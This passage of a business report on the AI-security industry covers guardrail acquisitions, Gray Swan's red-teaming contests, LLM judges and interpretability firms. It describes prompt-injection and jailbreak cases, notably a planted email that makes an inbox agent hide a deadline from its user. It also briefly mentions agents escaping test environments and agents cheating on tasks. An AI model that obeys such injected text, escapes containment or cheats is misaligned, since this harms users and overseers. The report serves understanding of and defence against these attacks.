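| Lakera | Check Point | Firewalls |
| SPLX | Zscaler | Secure access to the internet and applications |
| Cyata | Check Point | Firewalls |

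Like Cisco, these buyers could add a check for prompt injection to products that their customers already used. Check Point has more than 100,000 customers. Check Point (2026) reported revenue of $2.7 billion for 2025, up 6% from the year before. It paid about $190 million in cash for Lakera, net of cash acquired, which is less than two months of its operating cash flow. A chance to enter a market growing faster than its own revenue must have looked cheap at that price.

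Press estimates at the time of the deal were much higher, at $300 million. Shares, later payments or retention pay could explain some of the difference, as they may have with Robust Intelligence, or the estimates may have been wrong. Either way, prices in early news reports of these deals warrant some caution. Lakera's investors did well even at the lower figure, which is more than nine times what the company raised in its 2024 round.

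It is less clear that Check Point needed Lakera's technology. In an announcement that ITPro quotes, the company praised Lakera's "superior precision". In engineering, precision is the share of alarms that are real, and a free detector easily beat Lakera's default setting on that measure in the prompt-injection test. Horizon-Labs had assembled its training data from public datasets. Capable detectors were free, and some came from the labs themselves, so a company of Check Point's size could surely have built a guardrail.

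But Check Point would have needed time, and its competitors were already buying guardrail vendors. Lakera came with large corporate customers, a well-known game and 70 people who had worked on little besides AI security, 11 of them with doctorates. Check Point planned to make the Zurich office its global centre for AI research, which suggests that the staff were a major reason for the purchase, as they were when Snowflake and Apple bought monitoring companies.

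### What became of the products

Lakera's products stayed on sale, unlike WhyLabs's platform. Lakera Guard became Check Point AI Guardrails. Check Point's *Assess, monitor, protect and control your AI agents* lists it beside a red-teaming service as part of a larger platform that covers employees' use of AI and a company's own applications and agents. A customer gets more protection from one supplier, but it is harder to tell how much anyone pays for the original product.

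One addition closer to AI safety is a detector for "dangerous deviations", which checks whether an agent's actions are straying from its task. Customers can also list the tools that an agent may use. Either feature might stop an agent that goes wrong by itself, but there is no evidence yet that either does. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left loss of control out of their test because they judged that it doesn't apply to filters of this kind, and Liu's attacks all came from outsiders.

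In February 2026 Check Point announced another acquisition, Cyata, which finds the AI agents running inside a company and tracks what they can reach. Cyata was about two years old and had raised $8.5 million in its seed round, according to Globes' *Check Point buys 3 Israeli startups for over $150m*. Check Point bought two other startups at the same time. SecurityWeek cites an estimate of about $150 million for all three, including $85 million for one of the others, which leaves at most about $65 million for Cyata.

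Investors still see room for newcomers. On 24 November 2026 Dante Security, less than a year old, announced $10 million in seed funding led by the venture firm NFX (Dina, 2026, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*). An agent typically works with a real employee's login, so older security tools treat its actions as approved. Dante's software finds a company's agents, compares what each one did with what it was told to do, and assigns each a named human owner. The company says it is signing up its first paying customers. Its product is similar to Cyata's, so its investors can point to one large security company that has already bought such a tool.

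## Gray Swan and testing for frontier labs

Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, also collects attacks by letting the public try to break AI models. Its players attack the frontier labs' own models, some before release, instead of a puzzle like the one Lakera built. The labs help pay for the prizes. Gray Swan uses the attack data and reputation it gains to sell protection to ordinary businesses.

### From a research paper to a company

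Carnegie Mellon University professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded Gray Swan with Andy Zou, a doctoral student there. *Investing in Gray Swan*, an essay by Wing Venture Capital, one of the company's investors, credits Fredrikson with helping establish model inversion, a way to recover private facts about a model's training data from its answers. According to Carnegie Mellon, Kolter developed the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning a proof that small changes to an input can't change the result.

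In 2023 Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and another researcher, Zifan Wang, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for text that would make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Text found using open models often worked on closed ones too. The Bradford Era (2024) reports that the team got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes.

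Both results had commercial value. A company could sell the automated search as software. Attacks also carried over from one model to another, so what a tester learned from one customer's model could help protect the next customer's.

Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024. That October it introduced AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, agents built on the best models of the time held up poorly against even basic jailbreaks.

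### Arena, Shade and Cygnal

Gray Swan runs its contests on a site called Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first one, held in September 2024. Contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. The best player on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. By late 2026, Arena had run 19 contests and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of test results. Gray Swan also runs private contests for labs, sometimes on models without safeguards. Participants in these contests are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements.

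Shade is a language model trained on Arena's attacks. It probes a customer's system and adapts to the system's responses. Customers can run it before launch and again each time their developers change the code.

Cygnal is a guardrail much like Lakera's, and customers write their own policies for it to enforce. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's own announcement, calls Cygnal faster and more accurate than other products but gives no figures.

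Gray Swan uses attack records from Arena, which number more than a million according to Link, to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal.

Following a single attack is the easiest way to see how a contest leads to a filter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest scenario in which an agent checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. The contestant controls the text of one marketing email and tries to make the agent mark another email, about an important deadline, as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user never hears about it.

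When a contestant submits an attack, a program checks whether the agent marked the email as read, and a second model grades whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. If the attack passes, Gray Swan sends it to the lab that made the model, and the full set of contest data to the British and American governments' AI institutes. It also adds the record to its own training data. Months later, a business that uses Cygnal might let an agent read its customers' emails. If the training has worked, Cygnal will block a message that uses a similar trick.

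Dziemian and colleagues, who include employees of several labs and both institutes, document the steps up to the sharing of data, but only Gray Swan and its investors vouch for the later ones. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published a test of whether Cygnal catches more attacks after a contest than before. The contests do at least produce the right kind of data for training detectors. Liu found that detectors need training on attacks placed in the kind of text agents read, and Gray Swan's recent contests hide attacks in emails, code and web pages.

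### The 2025 contest

Gray Swan's best-documented contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reports the results. Contestants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one, an agent working as a medical clerk had access to 100 patients' records and had to keep each patient's details from the others. In another, contestants tried to get a sales agent to charge at least $350 for a vial of insulin, despite a legal limit of $35.

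The site hid the models' names and added new scenarios every week. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, with repeated successes against every model.

The paper also measures success by session, which can contain many attempts. By that measure, 12.7% of attacks succeeded overall. Contestants typed direct attacks to the agent and hid indirect ones in material the agent read.

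| What the contestant tried to cause | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Pursuit of a forbidden goal | 7.0% | None tried | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. The fictional bank's agent has to read whatever customers upload, so it is exposed to both kinds of attack.

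Even the lower rates give little protection against someone who keeps trying, because the chance of at least one success grows with each try. If the tries are independent, a 5.7% success rate becomes 44% after ten tries, and a 27.1% rate becomes 96%. The researchers saw a similar rise when they replayed a selection of 4,700 strong attacks against 19 models. With one try per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, most models, including two that hadn't been in the contest, failed in nearly all of them.

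Customers can't protect themselves from attacks just by buying a more capable model. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar abilities but differed widely in how well they resisted attacks. Anthropic's Claude models resisted them best overall. Attacks that broke the most resistant models also tended to break weaker ones, which supports Gray Swan's idea of testing frontier models first and selling what it learns to everyone else.

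An automated system made the first decision on each attack, and contestants could appeal to human experts. The UK government institute coordinated the judging with its American counterpart, which Gray Swan announced as a co-judge only four days before the contest closed. This oversight made it harder for Gray Swan to inflate the number of successes, which it might have wanted to do because it sells protection. However, the UK institute was not fully independent, since it also sponsored the contest and helped write the paper.

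### Later contests

In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a contest on indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a marketing email. The contest had 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and a prize pool of $40,000. Most attacks had to succeed without leaving any sign in the agent's final reply. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

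These figures are not directly comparable with the much higher 27.1% for indirect attacks a few months earlier, because Dziemian and colleagues count attempts and the earlier paper counts sessions. Measured by attempts, the two contests had similar rates, 3.2% and 3.4%, and attackers generally had to do more in the later one.

Contestants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the agent's whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But successes grew in proportion to attempts for every model, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, someone who sends 1,000 emails containing an attack has a 99% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

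This time software did the regular judging. The UK institute helped to design the scenarios and sponsored the contest along with several labs.

Gray Swan has continued the series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the lab Reflection AI, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes. A broader contest in November tested 24 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia.

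Good contestants become harder to find as models improve. Attacking an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. He said the Arena community of about 15,000 people would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it engaged. The redesigned site offers beginner challenges, training certificates and a way to move on to real tests, which should help replace people who drop out.

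An agent under attack in the contests might escape its test environment, so Gray Swan monitors the agents for signs of this. Its rules require a person to steer each agent, and it bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

### Forty million dollars

On 28 May 2026, Gray Swan announced a $40 million Series A led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona. The other investors were Obvious Ventures, Snowflake Ventures, Hudson River Trading, Samsung Next and Magarac Venture Partners, an earlier investor. Gray Swan said it had more than 20 customers, including labs and large businesses.

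Snowflake, a Gray Swan investor that hired TruEra's staff in 2024, has built Gray Swan's Cygnal guardrail into its AI products, so its customers can turn it on where they already keep their data. Gray Swan has thus stayed independent while gaining some of the access to a large company's customers that Lakera and Robust Intelligence had to be acquired to get.

Outside sources confirm much of what Gray Swan says about its work for the labs. Link counts mentions of the company in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which labs describe a model's risks and tests, and anyone can check them. Dziemian's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Reflection AI's report describes both Shade and the contests. A mention in a system card shows that a lab used Gray Swan's tests, but it is not evidence that Cygnal works well for a bank.

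The business figures are weaker. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* reports that annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions) grew more than tenfold in two quarters but gives no starting figure, and tenfold growth is much easier from $200,000 than from $5 million. Madrona also reports high praise from the security chiefs it consulted, but it was announcing its own investment. The "more than 15,000 researchers" in the company's announcement seem to be mostly members of an online chat group, since that is how Kahn says the community was measured. Far fewer people took part in either contest described above.

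### Kolter's two jobs

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The next month he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee after Altman, the chief executive, left the committee. Fortune (2024) suggested that the change was meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model it considers unsafe. It is now part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company.

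Kolter is also Gray Swan's chief scientist, and OpenAI is one of Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan's tests help OpenAI show that a model is safe, and Kolter's committee then decides whether it is safe enough to release. He might trust those tests more than he should, or favor Gray Swan over its competitors. He might also hesitate to block a release if that would upset an important customer.

OpenAI's competitors have a different reason to worry, because Gray Swan also tests their models, some of them before release. Kolter, a director of OpenAI, therefore helps run a company that holds sensitive information about OpenAI's rivals. His committee will also receive the complete findings of the four outside research groups now working inside OpenAI. Two of them, Apollo and Goodfire, sell their own products and may one day compete with Gray Swan.

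The strongest argument in Kolter's favour is that few people know as much about how language models fail, and a safety committee without such a person would be easier to mislead. Kolter has also argued for outside scrutiny, telling The Bradford Era, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." He has been open about holding both jobs. OpenAI mentioned Gray Swan when it announced his appointment, and Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists both positions.

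OpenAI's rivals also seem satisfied. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all sponsored the October 2026 contest, though they would have the most to lose from a leak. The published results don't consistently favour OpenAI either. Anthropic's models did best in both contests described in the papers, though OpenAI's have done very well in some recent tests. Gray Swan keeps the questions in its own benchmarks private so that labs can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests to check the results.

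Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't settle how it will be handled, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rule on whether Kolter steps aside when the committee discusses Gray Swan's results or contracts. By contrast, when the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's announcement included a recusal commitment linked to his post as a senior technical adviser.

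Dan Hendrycks, another Gray Swan co-founder, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. Critics said Gray Swan could profit from the testing the bill would require. In July 2024 Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company and stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

Evaluators can also publish where their money comes from. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* commits the nonprofit to disclosing each year how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 32% came from donations by Anthropic employees, 6% came from donations by OpenAI employees, and none came from the labs themselves. Transluce also promises to say whether a lab paid for an evaluation. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy alongside its test results but doesn't appear to have disclosed how much of its revenue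 comes from OpenAI.

A recusal rule and a revenue figure would address much of the criticism and would be easy to provide, but Gray Swan would still benefit from Kolter's seat on the OpenAI board. Wing advertises "a Chief Scientist embedded at the center of frontier AI governance" as a reason to invest, and Madrona also mentions the board seat. If the position helps Gray Swan raise money and win customers, the company profits from it even when Kolter recuses himself.

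### What Gray Swan gets from the labs

Gray Swan hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from labs rather than other businesses. Labs may well pay a lot, because they release models often, each release needs testing, and private contests with vetted experts are presumably expensive. The sponsors' prize money is a poor guide to what labs pay Gray Swan, because it goes to the contestants.

Even so, the investors seem to value Gray Swan's work with labs mainly because it helps the company sell to other customers. Wing calls the relationship "a wedge into the enterprise" and considers the company's accumulated attack data its most defensible asset. Link lists sales and marketing as the first use of the new money, ahead of closer partnerships with labs. Only six labs are named among the company's known users, so most of its 20-odd customers are probably other businesses. Gray Swan already worked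 with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, which suggests new business customers account for much of the recent growth, although larger lab contracts could also explain it.

Gray Swan gives the labs the attacks that broke their models, and the labs use them to make their next models more resistant to attack. This weakens the strategy, because businesses that rent those models then have less need for a filter trained on the same attacks. Wing responds that more businesses now fine-tune models or build their own agents, so they face the same problems as the labs with far fewer staff to handle them.

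Working with labs also leads Gray Swan to measure dangers that most businesses wouldn't pay to study. Its public tracker rates 54 models on how well their safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Another test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google DeepMind is also a customer, so being a customer evidently doesn't guarantee a good score. The past year's sponsored contests have mostly been about prompt injection, which worries labs and businesses because it threatens the products they sell.

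## Haize Labs, Alice and red-teaming as a service

Haize Labs, a New York startup, set out to generate attacks automatically, whereas Gray Swan gets them from contestants. Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, already had a large archive of online abuse and staff who had spent years studying it. By late 2026 Haize Labs belonged to a holding company that buys small software firms, while Alice had raised $280 million and was still independent.

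### Automating the search for failures

Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded Haize Labs in 2023, according to *Haize Labs*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. The jobs site Simplify's *Haize Labs* page lists a $12.5 million seed round led by the venture firm General Catalyst in August 2024. Plushcap's *Haize Labs*, a summary of another company's blog post, mentions a $100 million valuation, but neither Haize nor its investors appear to have confirmed it. The company's customers are better documented, and BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026) names Air Canada, Anthropic, Deloitte, Epic Games and OpenAI.

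Haize borrowed its method from fuzzing, which tests ordinary software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. In a 2025 talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era* (2025), Tang argued that a fixed set of test questions misses too many of the failures that keep AI applications from launching. Haize's software writes many varied inputs, runs the application on them, grades the outputs and uses the grades to decide what to try next. If one phrasing of a refund request gets a slightly worse answer than the others, the software tries more phrasings like it.

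A crash is easy to detect, but a bad answer isn't, and no one can read 100,000 answers. An automated judge has to grade them, and its accuracy limits how well the search works. This is probably why judges became so prominent among Haize's products. By May 2025 the home page of Haize Labs (2025) listed a product called Judge first, ahead of the stress-testing tool that gave the company its name. A company description on the review site FeaturedCustomers includes a promise to "discover and eliminate all failure modes", which no search of this kind can do.

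### How to build a judge and check it

A simple judge is a language model with a prompt that describes what to look for and a scale for its answer, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or 1 to 5. Single judges have known biases, and may favour whichever of two answers comes first, for instance, or an answer with a pleasing tone. *Verdict* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) describes Haize's free library for building better judges.

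The library offers several remedies. A developer can weight each score on a 1-to-5 scale by the probability the model assigns to it, instead of using the model's single answer. A judge that assigns 60% to 4 and 40% to 5 then gives a score of 4.4. The developer can also average the scores of several judges, have a second judge check the first one's explanation, or have two models argue opposite sides before a third decides.

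Kalra and Tang tested such combinations on existing datasets. On ExpertQA, where specialists in fields such as medicine and law had marked AI answers as factual or not, GPT-4o alone agreed with the experts 64.7% of the time. Three GPT-4o judges, each followed by a checker, reached 79.2%. This was a large gain from the same model, but it took about six calls per answer. The other results were weaker. On XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, the combined judge scored a record 96.4%, two prompts better than GPT-4o alone. On JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct answer from a pair, so guessing would score 50%, the debate method raised GPT-4o from 56.6% to 63.6%, still slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.

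A customer has to check a judge against its own people's ratings, because good results on public datasets don't show that the judge suits a particular business. Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, passes on the consultant Hamel Husain's advice to find one expert in the subject and have her mark each answer pass or fail, with a written reason. One expert is more consistent than several, and the reasons help to improve the judge's prompt.

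Suppose the invented bank's expert marks 200 conversations and fails 20 of them. A useless judge that passes everything would agree with her 90% of the time. A real judge catches 14 of the 20 failures and wrongly fails 9 of the 180 good conversations, so it agrees with her on 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. That looks hardly better. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

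where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the expert and the judge had each handed out the same number of fails at random. Here *p*ₑ is 80.8%, which gives the real judge a kappa of 0.61. The useless one scores zero.

Even an imperfect judge can measure how often the agent fails. This one catches a share *d* = 70% of failures and wrongly flags a share *f* = 5% of good conversations. If it flags a share *r* of all conversations, the true failure rate is about (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). For example, if the judge flags 8.25% of conversations in a month, the true failure rate is about 5%. The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and a new model with a different writing style can change them.

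Judges are also slow and inconsistent. In one test in *VERA* (2026), a three-judge setup took 36 seconds per example, while a single call took 14. That is fine for an overnight test but too slow for a guardrail. To address this, Haize trained its own judge, j1-micro, by reinforcement learning. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran unchanged judges ten times over the same answers and found that their verdicts varied. The bank should therefore rerun its judge a few times before it blames a model update for a small drop in quality.

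### Haize joins a holding company

By September 2026 Haize was building AI agents for large businesses and including its judges, tests and guardrails with them. That month, Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys niche software firms and adds AI to their products, announced that it had bought Haize for an undisclosed price. Dina (2026) reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that Tang became Beacon's vice president of AI research, Li moved with him, and the team became Beacon's research group. Beacon owns 45 companies, whose customers range from campgrounds to construction firms.

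Haize had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its new job is to make AI dependable for companies that will never train a model. Tang seems to have wanted this change. He said large corporations would have plenty of AI anyway, and Haize already ran a free programme for small businesses. But the sale probably removes an independent tester from the market, though Beacon hasn't said whether outside customers can keep buying Haize's products.

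The sale is also poor evidence of red-teaming's market value. General Catalyst, which led Haize's seed round, had co-led Beacon's $225 million round three months earlier (Chowdhry, 2026, *Beacon Raises $225 Million Series C to Expand AI-Native Operating System*). With stakes in both companies, it had reasons to favor the deal regardless of the price.

### Alice's archive

ActiveFence began in 2018 by helping social networks find violent content, fraud and extremist propaganda. Its analysts tracked how hostile groups changed their methods to avoid detection, and they kept what they learned in a database called Rabbit Hole. According to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*, the company realised after ChatGPT's release that it could use this knowledge to test AI models. The company laid off 22 people, about 7% of its staff, in March 2025 and renamed itself Alice in January 2026,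 according to headlines on CTech's *ActiveFence* page.

Before a lab releases a model, Alice's researchers send it malicious prompts and give it agent tasks, looking for jailbreaks, prompt injection and behaviour the lab didn't intend. Alice (2026) names Anthropic, Google and Cohere as customers for this work and says it serves eight of the ten leading labs. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, wouldn't tell Bloomberg which models it had tested, so outsiders can't connect the work to specific releases. Alice also sells businesses simulated attacks and a guardrail for use after release. Google and Meta also use its technology to protect users of their platforms, so Alice may have already had contacts at AI developers that Haize had to build from scratch.

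In August 2026 Alice raised $140 million in a round led by Apax Digital. Its announcement gave no valuation. *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'* (Dina, 2026) recounts that Schwartz told Bloomberg the valuation was close to $1 billion, while Calcalist reported $700 million to $800 million and Globes reported $800 million. These figures may be consistent, because a valuation can either exclude or include the new money. Adding $140 million to $800 million gives $940 million, which a chief executive could fairly call close to $1 billion. No one involved has confirmed this explanation.

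In *ActiveFence announces arrival with $100 million in funding*, Orbach (2021) put the company's value at more than $500 million. It is now valued at $800 million, which means its value has grown by less than 10% a year, including the money investors added. The new price is about eight times its annual recurring revenue, which is approaching $100 million, while Dynatrace agreed to pay more than twenty times revenue for Arize. Alice's investors may have treated part of that revenue as coming from an older, slower-growing business. The company says its AI work grew more than 500% in two years, but it hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from AI.

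Alice may also have described the danger more strongly than its evidence supports. Its announcement cited the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that attackers still break well-defended models at a high rate and that new attacks are outpacing defences. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) said the same report found that harmful outputs have become harder to obtain, although rephrasing a request can still work.

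### Irregular and dangerous capabilities

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, specialises in measuring whether a frontier model could carry out a cyberattack. Its tests cover finding and exploiting software flaws, moving through a simulated company network and avoiding detection. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its evaluations in their system cards. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by Redpoint and Sequoia, the firm that first backed Robust Intelligence.

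Haize and Alice mostly test whether a system does something its owner has forbidden. Irregular tests whether a model can do things like break into a network, which helps a lab decide how much protection the model needs before release. A model that can't do these things is less dangerous even if someone jailbreaks it. A bank has little reason to buy such a test, so Irregular's natural customers are a few labs and governments. It depends on each of them far more than a guardrail vendor depends on one bank.

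### Expert hours and subscriptions

A red-teaming company can charge for experts' time or for software. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Suppose two companies each charge $120,000 a year, and an hour of an expert's time costs either of them $150. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Per customer, per year | Expert project | Software subscription |
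|---|---|---|
| Price | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Experts' time | $60,000 (400 hours) | $6,000 (40 hours) |
| Computing | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| Gross profit | $54,000 | $96,000 |
| Gross margin | 45% | 80% |

The software company looks much better, but gross margin excludes the cost of the engineers who build the product. If they cost $3 million a year, the software company needs 72 customers before it makes more than the project company. With 20 customers, about as many as Gray Swan reported in May, the software company loses about $1.1 million, while the project company makes about $1.1 million. With 100, the software company makes $6.6 million and the project company makes $5.4 million. The project company would also need 25 testers to serve 100 customers, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year on projects, and people that skilled are hard to find.

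Test results also become outdated whenever the underlying model changes. A bank whose supplier updates its model four times a year would pay $480,000 for four full projects. Software can repeat its tests overnight for little more than the cost of computing, so customers also have a reason to prefer a subscription. Investors are backing similar automation in ordinary security. *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) reports a $40 million investment in the company, whose agents hack customers' software to find its weaknesses.

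But automated attacks also go out of date, and people have to devise new ones. More than 150 of Alice's roughly 400 employees are researchers, and Schwartz told Globes that trustworthy AI requires experts who challenge the models every day. It isn't clear from Alice's recurring revenue whether people or software do most of the work, so its gross margin could be close to either column of the table.

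### What a clean report proves

A clean report is weak evidence of safety, since the testers may have run out of time before finding a flaw. But it does indicate that known attacks don't work, last year's repairs have held, and a casual attacker will probably give up.

For ordinary use, the bank can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests that resemble its real traffic, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about one conversation in 1,000 fails. If an automated judge graded the tests and catches only 70% of failures, the limit rises to about one in 700. At 50,000 conversations a day, that is up to about 70 failures daily.

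This arithmetic doesn't apply to attackers, who keep looking for a message that works instead of choosing messages at random. Gray Swan's contests suggest that a determined group usually finds one. A clean report also doesn't cover tools or permissions that the bank adds later.

The choice of measure can make an image generator look safer than it is. In November 2026 Alice tested 14 image generators on 1,510 adversarial prompts and found that generators with high refusal rates still produced unsafe images. For example, a generator could refuse 800 of 1,000 such prompts but produce unsafe images for 150 of the other 200.

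Clients should also consider what else the tester sells. A company that also sells guardrails, as Gray Swan does, gains from finding faults, while one that hopes for a contract renewal may prefer not to embarrass the manager who hired it. A bank can guard against both by asking for a record of every attack attempted, the hours spent and the exact version tested. It could also plant ten faults in a copy of its agent before testing begins. If the testers find nine of them and nothing else, the bank has much better reason to trust the result than if they find three.

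## Goodfire and the sale of interpretability

Goodfire sells tools for interpreting and changing the numbers that pass through a model as it produces an answer, whereas red-teaming companies judge an AI system by what it writes and does. Its customers include an online retailer that filters messages to its AI agents and a biotechnology company that wanted to know how its own model detects a disease.

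### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much by itself, because a concept such as a refund usually appears as a pattern across many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break each activation down into a few patterns, called features, out of tens of thousands. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how the company built one. It ran a large set of real chatbot conversations through Llama 3 and recorded the activations at layer 19. For each activation *x*, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths, *h*, and then uses them to make a copy of the activation,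 *x̂*:

*h* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Bh* + *b*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to make the following total as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + β × (the sum of the strengths in *h*)

The first part measures how inaccurate the copy is. The second grows with the number and strength of the features used, and β sets its weight.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, 3 and 4. In the autoencoder's copy, each unit of a "money" feature adds (1, 0), each unit of a "complaint" feature adds (0, 1), and each unit of a "refund request" feature adds (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can copy the activation with 3 units of money and 4 of complaint, a total strength of 7, or with 5 units of refund request, a total of 5. Both copies are exact, so training favours the one with the lower total, and someone reading the output sees one meaningful feature.

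The features come without names, so Goodfire collected passages in which a feature was active and asked Anthropic's Claude what they had in common. It then checked each label by giving a model four passages and asking which one, judging by the label, had activated the feature. The labels were often poor for the features with the most influence on the model's answers. Many of those features are active on punctuation, and Claude tended to describe the punctuation mark and miss what the feature recorded about the surrounding text.

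### Steering and probes

Steering means changing a feature's strength while the model is running. In the invented example, suppose the true activation is (3.1, 4), so the copy, (3, 4), misses 0.1. Doubling the refund feature from 5 to 10 changes the copy to (6, 8). The software adds back the missing 0.1 and passes (6.1, 8) to the next layer. The model will probably talk about refunds more. Setting the feature to zero or below should make it talk about them less.

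To find features worth changing, Goodfire's software calculates how much a small increase in each one would raise the score of the model's chosen token compared with the average token. But changing some features has almost no effect, even though changing similar ones works well. Goodfire suspects that part of those features is computed in later layers, which the autoencoder doesn't cover.

Duplicate features are another problem. Two copies of the refund feature at 2.5 units each incur the same training penalty as one at 5, so training does not favour merging them. Goodfire found that strengthening one copy usually works, but that suppressing a behaviour often requires changing several. This is a drawback for safety customers, who usually want to stop a behaviour.

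A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. It is trained on activations from labeled examples, such as messages with and without a phone number. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An SAE probe uses feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activation. Either kind of input adds very little computation if the model is already running.

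### From a public demo to custom projects

Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, two of Goodfire's founders, came from the recruiting startup RippleMatch. The third, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons |
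| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire's first product, released in September 2024, was a free chat window where anyone could adjust Llama 3's features and see how its answers changed. Its next product, Ember, let developers do this from their own software. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* presented Ember as a platform that would work with any model. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called this kind of research "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

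By February 2026 Goodfire had retired the demo and its programming interface. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of its third funding round, says the company now works "deeply and selectively" with partners, including Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. It says the platform can be used to shape how models behave and to extract scientific knowledge from them. Shaping behavior includes using interpretability during training, which is more controversial than using it to read a finished model. Goodfire also moved from sparse autoencoders towards studying the geometry of activations, for reasons Balsam and McGrath explain in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

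The change of product suggests that few developers would pay to adjust features themselves. A business that wants a more polite chatbot can usually rewrite the chatbot's instructions instead. Goodfire sells even its current platform, Silico, alongside projects staffed by its own researchers.

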